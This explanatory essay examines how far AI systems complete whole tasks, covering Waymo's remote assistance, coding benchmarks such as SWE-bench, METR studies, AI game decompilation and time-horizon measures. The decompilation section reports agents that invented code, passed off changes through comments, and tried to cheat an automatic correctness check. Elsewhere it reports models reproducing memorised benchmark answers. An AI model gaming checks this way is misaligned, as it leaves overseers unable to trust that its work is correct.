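Waymo's taxis have nobody in the driver's seat. A passenger orders one with an app and rides to an address, so the car completes a whole task. By July 2026 anyone could do this at any hour in more than ten American cities, according to Waymo.

The trips stay within limits that Waymo has gradually widened. Waymo maps roads in detail before it offers rides on them. It opened its service in Dallas and Houston to people on a waiting list in February 2026 and to everyone in August. In August it was still preparing to start driverless tests on Dallas freeways, which it described as the last stage before carrying passengers on them. It planned to carry its own employees first in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. In practice, Level 4 means that the company decides where the system is ready and the cars carry passengers only there.

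Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 270 million miles by the end of June 2026. *Alphabet首席执行官：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超过3亿英里* (新浪汽车, 2026) reported that Alphabet's chief executive put the total above 300 million in late October. Waymo calculates that, over the 270 million miles, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have been, and in 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. The 82% reduction represents 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,025. The comparison covers Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, and it counts crashes regardless of fault.

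Those are the company's own calculations, but outsiders have also found a large difference. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, compared about 50 million Waymo miles with human driving. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The advantage varied by city, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception.

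Quartz (2026) points out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so their safety record has little bearing on a snowy mountain pass. Fatal crashes are also too rare for a reliable comparison of deaths. Americans die on the road at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers might have had three or four fatal crashes in 270 million miles. The injury figures are much more reliable because they are based on many more events.

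Besides driving, a taxi driver lifts suitcases, calms ill or frightened passengers and deals with the other motorist after a collision. Waymo has automated the driving, which is most of a taxi driver's working day, and has moved some of the other work to employees, including support agents who talk to riders and a team that responds to crashes.

### The people who answer when the car is unsure

On 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told the Senate Commerce Committee that some of the people who advise Waymo's cars work in the Philippines. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who was questioning him, called this "completely unacceptable". In *remote assistance*, a distant person sends advice or approval to a car that controls its own movements. Waymo had written publicly about the practice in 2024, but many people learned from the hearing that a driverless car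 may still get help from a person.

*Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (Miller, 2026) describes what happens when a Waymo car reaches roadworks where some of the cones have been knocked over. If the software has low confidence about which lane is open, the car slows or stops and sends its sensor data to a remote agent. The agent replies that, for example, the right lane is closed and the left one is free. The software compares the answer with its own sensor data, then drives on, requests help again or stays where it is.

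Waymo defended the system in a letter to Markey, reported in *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (Reuters, via Interaksyon, 2026). The company wrote that its agents "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle" and that the car can reject their suggestions. About 70 agents are on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities. They do not watch the cars continuously. The software contacts them when it meets an ambiguous situation, the advice arrives within seconds, and most of the time the car has resolved the question by itself. The one exception to the rule against remote control is that a team in the United States can make a stopped car creep forward at 2 miles per hour to clear a lane. Waymo said that nobody had done this outside training.

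Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars. So nobody outside the companies can calculate what share of trips the cars complete without help.

Waymo's published numbers put a rough limit on how much of the driving its agents could do. Its mileage rose by about 50 million between the end of March and the end of June, or some 23,000 miles an hour around the clock. If about 70 agents were still on duty, there were more than 300 miles of driving per agent every hour, which at city speeds means about 20 moving cars. One person can't drive 20 cars at once, but could answer a question from each of them every hour, which would be a good deal of help.

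Markey's office also criticised Waymo's use of overseas agents and the delay in their connections. About half of Waymo's agents are overseas, and Waymo requires them to hold a local driving licence, not an American one. This is a reasonable worry because traffic rules differ. Signals take an average of 250 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an overseas agent, compared with 150 milliseconds for an agent in the United States. The research that Markey's office cites found that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but the delay seems less important when agents are giving advice. A Waymo agent needs seconds to answer anyway, so an extra tenth of a second hardly matters if the car has stopped, though it could matter a great deal if the car is still moving.

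More seriously, according to Markey's office, the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car failed to reject incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out while children were boarding. Waymo had told Markey only that its system "can" reject suggestions, and the incident does not contradict that. Zoox had gone further and promised that its cars would not act on guidance that conflicted with reality.

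Philip Koopman, an engineer with about 30 years' work on self-driving car safety, thinks the remote staff are drivers "in a very real sense". In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he disputes the company's description, at the hearing, of an agent's advice as "just one additional input" to the car. He answers that an accelerator pedal has also been just one input to a car's computer for decades, and the person pressing it is still driving. He mentions a reported Waymo mishap in which an agent told the car the colour of a traffic light. Koopman distinguishes being in charge of a task from doing all of it, even if the car remained in charge, as Waymo could argue. He suggests that the car may drop to Level 2 for some tens of seconds whenever it asks for help, then return to Level 4.

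Miller thinks remote assistance is sensible engineering and compares it to air traffic control. Taxi drivers radio their dispatchers and truckers call their managers, and people don't take this as evidence that they can't drive. A car that stops for remote help is also safer than one that continues when uncertain. Miller criticizes the industry for preferring not to talk about it. He notes that some Chinese companies, including Baidu's Apollo Go, go further than assistance, with staff who can drive the cars remotely.

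Koopman has the stronger argument about the word "driver". An air traffic controller tells pilots about things they cannot see, such as another aircraft in cloud, whereas Waymo's agent interprets what the car's own cameras have recorded. J3016 counts recognising things on the road as part of the driving task, so a human agent who reports that a light is red has done a step of the driving. Koopman's suggestion about Level 2 fits less well, because a Level 2 driver can grab the wheel at once, while the agent can only send advice that the car may reject.

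Miller is right that asking for help does not make the automation a sham. Koopman himself says that the important question is whether the car and its remote staff are safe together, and the crash record already measures that, since those 270 million miles include whatever help the agents gave. But the record can't measure how much the cars could do alone. Strictly, a trip counts as end-to-end if the car never asked for help, but not if an agent read the traffic light for it. Waymo has certainly completed trips without asking for help, and these are probably the great majority, but it won't publish the proportion.

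### Does better driver assistance lead to a driverless car?

If a Level 2 system kept improving until its driver had almost nothing to correct, the maker could in principle tell the driver to stop watching. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), by its engineer Srikanth Thirumalai, rejects this route to full autonomy as "a false summit", a peak that looks like the top of the mountain until the climber gets there. The post does not name Tesla, but Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* interprets the lesson as aimed at Tesla.

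Thirumalai's reason is that a human in the car keeps engineers from seeing some of the situations they need to learn about. A driver who brakes because the car seems to be drifting toward a cyclist may prevent a crash, but then no one finds out what the car would have done. Waymo concludes that a company needs a system built for Level 4 from the start, and needs miles with no human in the car to mature it.

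Waymo has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) observed that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favour the company with the longest head start. Supervised miles are also a stage in Waymo's own method. That summer it was testing a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, with a specialist on board before trying it without one. The disagreement is about whether supervised miles can provide most of the development a driverless car needs, and whether a product that people use as driver assistance can become driverless.

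Tesla's argument rests on the size of its fleet. On an October 2025 earnings call (transcribed by AlphaStreet), Elon Musk said that Tesla had millions of cars on the road that "with a software update become full self-driving cars", and was building a couple of million more each year. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) reported that the supervised system had 1.74 million active subscriptions by the autumn of 2026. A fleet of that size encounters unusual situations far more often than a few thousand taxis could. If the missing element is experience of rare events, Tesla collects it faster, although drivers' corrections make part of the record harder to interpret.

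Since June 2025 Tesla has also run its own taxi service. The first cars in Austin carried an employee to supervise, and Tesla began rides without one in Dallas and Houston in April 2026. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) puts the distance driven without an onboard supervisor at 380,000 miles in late July and more than a million by 3 September. The total was close to two million by the end of that month. The service now also runs in Miami, Orlando and Tampa, but California still requires a supervisor in the cars Tesla operates around San Francisco.

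Tesla's driverless miles count against the strongest reading of Waymo's claim, because Tesla started from driver assistance and now carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. Outsiders can't tell how safe these trips are, since Tesla has published no detailed safety data for them and the distance is still short. At the human rate in the Insurance Institute's study, two million miles would produce about eight crashes, and a service twice as safe as people, or half as safe, could easily record a similar number by chance. Waymo's total mileage is about 150 times larger.

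Tesla told Markey in a letter that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo says it does not use such teleoperation on the road, apart from the 2-mile-an-hour exception. Tesla, like the others, would not say how often its staff step in. "Without an onboard supervisor" is accurate about who is in the car, but it does not show how often someone was driving remotely.

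So far, Tesla's approach also looks more like Waymo's method than like Musk's software update. Tesla runs its own driverless passenger service in chosen cities, and in September it added the Cybercab, a vehicle designed for the purpose. The 1.74 million subscribers still have to watch the road. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reports that in October Tesla promised unsupervised driving in customers' own cars for 2027. The question it skipped was about upgrades for cars with its older HW3 computer. If those cars need new hardware, a software update will not be enough.

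## What does a coding benchmark score say about a software engineer's job?

The companies behind driverless cars won't publish how often their staff help. Outsiders can follow software work much more closely, because programmers do much of it in public on GitHub, a website that stores a project's code, bug reports and discussion of each change. SWE-bench Verified, the standard test of coding agents until early 2026, consists of 500 problems taken from those records. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved a third of them in August 2024, and by February 2026 the best model solved 80.9%. That figure is the share of these 500 problems the model solved, not the share of a software engineer's work that AI can do.

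### From bug report to score

SymPy is a free Python library for algebra. Someone reported that one of its functions, kernS, crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and included the error message. A contributor fixed the function and added a test to check that it returns the right expression. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives this as an example of a good problem.

An agent attempting the problem receives the bug report and a copy of SymPy's code from before the fix. It can't see the contributor's solution or the tests. It edits the files and submits its changes, called a patch. A program then runs two sets of tests. Tests in the first set failed on the old code and passed after the human fix, so they check whether the bug is gone. Tests in the second set passed both before and after that fix, so they check whether the agent broke something else. The agent gets credit only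 if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of the 500 problems it solves.

The problems in SWE-bench, released in 2023, come from 12 open-source Python projects. Many of the original bug reports were vague and many of the tests unfair, so OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 problems and removed 68.3% of them. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new set of 500, partly because the new set also had fewer long problems. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 fixes would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour. Those estimates assume the engineer can work out the solution.

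One problem that OpenAI criticised shows what the screening removed. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked if they were missing something. The developers could have made the setting work, but after some discussion they chose to leave it without effect and warn users that it would be removed in a later version. The hidden test required an agent to produce that exact warning after reading only the user's first message.

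The objection to that test was fair, but the discussion that the agent could not see was also engineering, since the developers were deciding how their software should behave. The screeners kept only problems with a clear report and a predictable answer, which made the benchmark a better measure of bug fixing but removed cases in which an engineer has to find out what people want.

| Part of an engineer's work | Who does it in SWE-bench Verified |
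|---|---|
| Deciding what the software should do and which bugs matter | The project's developers, before the test |
| Asking the person who reported the bug what they meant | Nobody |
| Setting up a computer on which the old code runs | The people who built the benchmark |
| Finding the fault and changing the code | The agent |
| Writing tests for the change | The developers who made the original fix |
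| Answering a reviewer's objections | Nobody |
| Releasing the change and repairing what it breaks later | Nobody |

The agent's row covers a large part of the work, and before 2023 programs could do very little of it. Fixing a bug also produces a result of its own, unlike reading an invoice. But passing tests are only a proxy for that result, because in a real project someone still has to accept the change.

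### What the maintainers turned down

METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, investigated that last point in a March 2026 study by Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush. The study drew headlines such as The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

The researchers recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. Together they reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's problems. The oldest model dated from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The maintainers worked on GitHub as they normally would, and nobody told them whether a person or a model had written a given patch. They accepted each patch or asked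 for changes, and gave a main reason.

The main comparison used reviews only of patches that had passed the automatic tests, and the researchers counted failed patches as rejected. They checked this shortcut on 31 failed patches covering 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

Maintainers disagree with each other and change their minds, so the researchers also mixed in 47 of the original human fixes. The projects had already accepted all of these, but this time the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR treated 68% as the highest acceptance rate that could reasonably be expected and scaled the models' results to it, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time counts as 50%. On average, acceptance was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score with this scaling and about 35 points below without it. Roughly half of the patches that passed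 the tests would not have gone into the project.

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the reported bug, even though the tests passed, and others fixed it but broke something else. The maintainers rejected many for poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

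A company that needs a bug fixed by Friday may not care much whether the patch follows the project's conventions. The maintainers do, because they or their successors will have to read and change the code for years. Both standards are legitimate, but a benchmark score measures only whether the patch fixes the bug.

The headline leaves out the caveat that METR stressed most, which is that each model had only one attempt. A human contributor normally revises a patch after a reviewer objects and sends it back. The researchers wrote that they were not claiming a limit on what the agents could do, and that better instructions could probably fix many of the quality problems. The review was also artificial in that the maintainers could not run the project's usual automatic checks and might have recognised some human fixes that were already in the code. On the other hand, METR told them to overlook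 missing tests, which helped the models.

The study also provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, which are several generations newer. METR found that maintainers' acceptance rate was rising about 10 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only the models that had been the best at their release. They call the evidence for this trend weak.

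### Tests that reject correct work

METR's results suggest that SWE-bench scores are too high, but OpenAI found errors that made them too low. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

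The most common flaw was a test that passed only solutions written in one particular way. One problem asks for an improvement to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The hidden tests try to load a function named get_annotation, the name the human programmer chose. That name isn't in the bug report, so an agent can do exactly what the user wanted and fail every test. In other problems, the tests covered more than the description. One SymPy change had fixed three separate bugs. The problem description covers only the third, so agents that fixed it correctly failed the tests for the other two.

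By these figures, about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, had serious flaws. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated 5% to 10%. The true share may be higher than 16%, since OpenAI examined only problems that o3 found hard. If 16% of the problems are close to impossible, a model that solves every sound problem scores about 84%. The best score at the time, 80.9%, was close to that limit, so models lost points partly because of flawed tests.

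The same audit found that high scores may be unreliable because models have seen some of the answers. The problems and their solutions are public, and the companies train their models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about the problems, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of one fix, including line numbers, from the problem's identification number alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not spell out. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes, so it could pass a flawed test that a capable agent without that knowledge might fail.

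OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic problems. The top score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

Some of the broken tests in SWE-Bench Pro are too strict, like the one for pylint. Others check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution passes. Human reviewers chose weak tests of this kind as the main fault in 9.4% of the problems, while the automated part of the audit found them in 4.1%. If 30% of the problems are broken, only 70% are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken problems that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. The model could have guessed an unstated requirement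 in some of these and submitted incomplete work that still passed in others.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate how well a system will perform in use, because they favour tasks that can be specified precisely and graded automatically. Subtracting a fixed percentage from the score can't correct for this, since the same hidden test may be too strict about a function's name and not check whether the code is maintainable.

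### When AI writes most of the code

Companies also describe their progress by the share of their own code that AI writes. In April 2025 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors that well over 30% of the company's new code involved engineers accepting suggestions from AI. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that AI was writing much of Anthropic's code. His prediction came too early for the industry as a whole, but by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

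These statements are about text. In a June 2024 post, Google Research described one measure, which divides the number of characters engineers accept from AI suggestions by the sum of those characters and the ones they type by hand. On that measure, an agent that produces a thousand lines of routine code in a minute contributes far more than an engineer who spends a week tracking down a fault and then types a single line.

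Suppose an engineer spends 30% of the week writing code, and the rest working out what to build, reading and reviewing other people's code, and dealing with failures. If AI takes over 90% of the writing and saves 90% of the time spent on it, 73% of the hours remain, plus the time needed to read what the AI wrote. This estimate can also understate the savings, because current agents do more than write code. They search a project for the cause of a fault, run the tests and review other agents' changes, and a count of lines written leaves out all of that work.

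Amodei drew the same distinction in his 2025 talk. He said a programmer would still have to specify what the software is for, make the main design decisions and judge whether a design is secure, though he expected AI to take over those parts eventually. Most reports of the prediction gave only the 90% figure.

Measuring hours directly is harder, but METR tried it in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 programmers in the trial had worked on their projects for about five years on average. They listed 246 tasks that they needed to do anyway, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%. With AI they took 19% longer, yet afterwards they still believed that it had made them about 20% faster.

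The best models of that period could solve roughly 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified without help, so the slowdown surprised METR and other experts. The later finding about maintainers explains a little of it. A patch that passes the tests but fails review still needs work from the programmer, and the programmers in the trial had high standards for projects they knew extremely well.

That result is now out of date. METR began a second round in August 2025 with newer tools, and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). Programmers who had also taken part in the first trial now finished an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. The experiment had also become less reliable, because some programmers refused to take part if it meant doing half of their work without AI,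 and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. These were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so METR thinks the true gain was larger, but it could not say by how much.

The best SWE-bench Verified score rose to about 80% between the two rounds. Even if the true time saving in the second round was twice the estimate for the returning programmers, they would have saved far less than 80% of their time.

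### Whole games, rebuilt from machine code

AI agents have taken over nearly all of the labour in one kind of software work that used to take years. When a company releases a video game, it converts the source code its programmers wrote into machine code, which computers can run but people can hardly read. Hobbyists reverse this conversion to find glitches, modify a game or make it run on new machines. In the strictest form, matching decompilation, the hobbyist writes source code that the same conversion turns into the game's original machine code, byte for byte.

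Chris Lewis, who decompiles Nintendo 64 games, wrote in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* (2025) that an agent working alone would not get far with this work, and that this approach was also less satisfying. By December of that year he had written another post, which Willison (2025) shared, about how unexpectedly effective one of Anthropic's models had become. Ten months later decomp.dev, the site where hobbyists tracked such projects, announced that it was closing. Its administrator, Encounter, explained that a game of moderate size used to take several people years, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra had broken the community side of the work. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that projects that once needed close collaboration had become trivial with AI.

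The most detailed account of such a project is *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026), in which the programmer Maurice Heumann describes three months of rebuilding a shooter. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies it as the 2009 game Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2. For the first month, three agents rewrote the game's functions one by one while a fourth reviewed their work. They got through about 80% of the game. The rebuilt game started, showed its menu and loaded maps, and Heumann and his helpers assumed the code was good.

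The code was easy to read but wrong. The agents invented some of the game's logic and dropped other parts that seemed unnecessary. They also replaced simple memory lookups with a method orders of magnitude slower. The reviewing agent let much of this through. It had no definition of a correct function, and when another agent left a comment justifying a change, it accepted the comment without checking the change against the original game.

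Heumann then added an automatic check that compared each rebuilt function with the original and passed or failed it. According to Tom's Hardware, the agents at first tried to cheat the check. By October 2026 the game was fully playable, 99% of its functions were present, and 83% matched the original byte for byte. Heumann put the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions.

Agents wrote the code for an entire commercial game while a few people supervised them. That is a far larger task than any in SWE-bench Verified, where the typical fix in METR's sample changed about 17 lines. But people chose the goal, kept rewriting the instructions, had the agents reread them every hour because the agents drifted off task, and worked out how to check the work. The agents therefore did not do the project end-to-end in the strict sense.

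According to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, many of the game decompilations finished in 2026 also relied on five or six years of volunteers' work, and AI mostly completed the last stretch, where such projects used to stall. But GambiConf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes a project that began with only the game itself, a 2001 Game Boy Advance title, and reached 51% with Claude Code. The models have also improved quickly. On SRE-Bench, a set of reverse-engineering problems built from private programs, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% at the first attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9%, according to OpenAI figures reported in Popular AI's *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (2026).

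### Work that comes with an answer key

Rebuilding a game suits agents because they can test each attempt against the original repeatedly and without supervision. Some paid engineering can be tested the same way. TechSpot notes that the approach works wherever someone can compare old and new outputs, such as when a bank replaces the ageing programs that process its transactions.

The finished game also contains decisions that an engineer would otherwise have to ask other people about, such as how far a player can jump and what the menu looks like. Its designers had already made those decisions in 2009, so the agents had to recover them rather than make their own. SWE-bench is similar, because its hidden tests contain the original developers' decisions.

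A function that passes the matching check can still be unreadable, and Lewis wants his to look like something a programmer might plausibly have written in the 1990s. *Matching Decompilation as a Verifier-Guided Task for Human-Centered Coding Agents* describes a system for running such projects in which human maintainers still judge style and legality. Quality varies more in projects that don't require a match. Encounter complained of "half-baked, barely-functional" versions that people rushed out ahead of the volunteers. Developers have also used AI to make free imitations of Adobe's and Microsoft's office and design programs, and Koebler calls these imitations mostly functional.

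*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on work that is easy to verify and on open-ended work. Its evidence comes from AI research. In a test described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), agents had to produce papers on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

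Two rejected papers are a small sample, and a reviewer who only accepts or rejects a paper can miss gradual progress. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports on 12 models from a three-year span that all tried to reproduce the same piece of research. Success appeared to arrive suddenly, but a finer measure showed steady improvement that had been visible years earlier. The first models were so far off that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade, and the task would have looked impossible to verify.

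An engineer's job mixes work that tests can check with work that takes judgment, often within an hour. A test can show whether kernS still crashes, but whether scikit-learn should repair a setting or retire it depends on who uses it and what the developers are willing to support, and there is no reference answer to compare the decision with.

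## Why do good results on single steps not add up to finished work?

Even when every step of a job has a right answer, a system can be good at each step and still seldom finish the job. Suppose that settling an invoice takes 20 steps, that software gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, and that one mistake spoils the result. The chance of getting the first two steps right is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In general, a system that gets each of n steps right with probability p finishes with probability pⁿ.

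| Success at each step | Tasks finished, 20 steps | Tasks finished, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | Under 0.01% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

To finish nine invoices in ten, the software has to be right about 99.5% of the time at every step.

The same formula explains why completion can go from rare to routine quickly. Over 100 steps, an agent with 95% success per step finishes about one task in 170. At 99% it finishes more than one in three, and at 99.9% it finishes nine in ten. That whole improvement raises the score on a test of single steps by less than five points. As a rule of thumb, halving the error rate per step changes the completion rate to its square root, so repeated halving takes it from 1% to 10%, then 32%, then 56%. Someone who counts only finished tasks could see almost no progress for years and then a jump,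 as in the LessWrong experiment where 12 models tried to reproduce the same research.

### Where the formula fails

The formula pⁿ is only correct if errors are independent, like separate coin tosses. Suppose a company has 20 suppliers who send equal numbers of invoices, and the software processes the invoices from 19 of them perfectly but gets every step wrong for the twentieth, whose layout it cannot read. It is then right on 95% of steps and 95% of invoices. If each invoice takes 20 steps and the software instead makes exactly one mistake on every invoice, in varying places, it is still right on 95% of steps but processes no invoice without error. An accuracy of 95% on steps is therefore consistent with any completion rate from 0 to 95%.

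AI agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. The non-profit METR normally runs an agent six times on each of its test tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance in every run, all six runs would have agreed on only about 3% of the tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which an agent's runs on a task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. If people know which tasks an agent can do, one that always completes the same third of them is more useful than one that completes every task a third of the time.

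A system also finishes more work if it notices its errors and can correct them. Suppose the invoice software catches nine in ten of its errors and retries those steps once, with the same 95% chance of success. Its success rate per step rises to 99.3%, and it finishes about 86% of invoices instead of 36%. If it catches only half of its errors, it finishes 59%. SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, corrected its aim this way before placing clips. But a robot can't undo cutting the wrong tube, and a company may not get back money it has paid to a fraudster.

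Real steps also differ in difficulty, and the hardest ones limit a project's success the most. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of its checks on models in training but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). If a project needed one check and one coding task, and their outcomes were independent, it would succeed about 20% of the time. Perfect checks would raise that only to 25%.

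### Eight successes out of eight

Estimating p takes many trials. SRT-H succeeded in eight trials out of eight, but a system with a true failure rate of 31% would do the same about one time in 20. The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 31%. Counting the 17 actions in each trial separately doesn't lower that limit. The 136 successes in a row limit the failure rate to about 2.2% per action if the actions are independent, and over 17 actions that compounds to the same 31%.

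For longer runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is close to three divided by the number of trials. A system needs about 60 successes in a row to show that it fails less than 5% of the time, and about 300 to show less than 1%. METR (2026) likewise estimates that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length to measure 99% reliability. Almost none of those tasks could be faulty. If 2% were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would conclude that no agent was 99% reliable at any length.

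### METR's time horizon

Steps are hard to count because a step can be a keystroke or an afternoon's work. METR measures a task by how long it takes a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced an agent's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half of the time.

To measure how long tasks take people, METR mostly hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do them as fast as they can. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, where the chance of success is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), t is the time the task takes people, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

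METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. If β is 1, an agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is a quarter of its 50% horizon. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in early 2025, GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes that August, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes in December. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working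 week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In the 2025 paper, it had doubled about every seven months. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would exceed 40.

The trend is much more certain than any single value. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the tests included few long tasks and METR had often estimated how long those tasks take humans instead of measuring it. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025. METR enlarged the set in January 2026, but METR (2026) acknowledged that the newest models already failed relatively few of the tasks. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were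 unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks.

Doublings of the time horizon also don't represent equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Another reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. On a mixture of easy and hard two-hour tasks, AI will fail more often than the curve for a typical two-hour task predicts.

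### What a long horizon does not mean

The hours in a five-hour horizon are the time a human would need for the task. Agents usually finish several times faster, so the figure doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for five hours. It also doesn't mean that a manager can safely hand over every task that takes a human less than five hours. METR notes that some work isn't worth automating below a 98% success rate, for instance when mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

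The figure applies to the kinds of task METR tests. When METR used the same method on tasks that require an agent to look at a screen and operate a computer, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer than for an experienced employee. A long task, as METR defines it, is more like fixing a complicated program in which each repair exposes another fault. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

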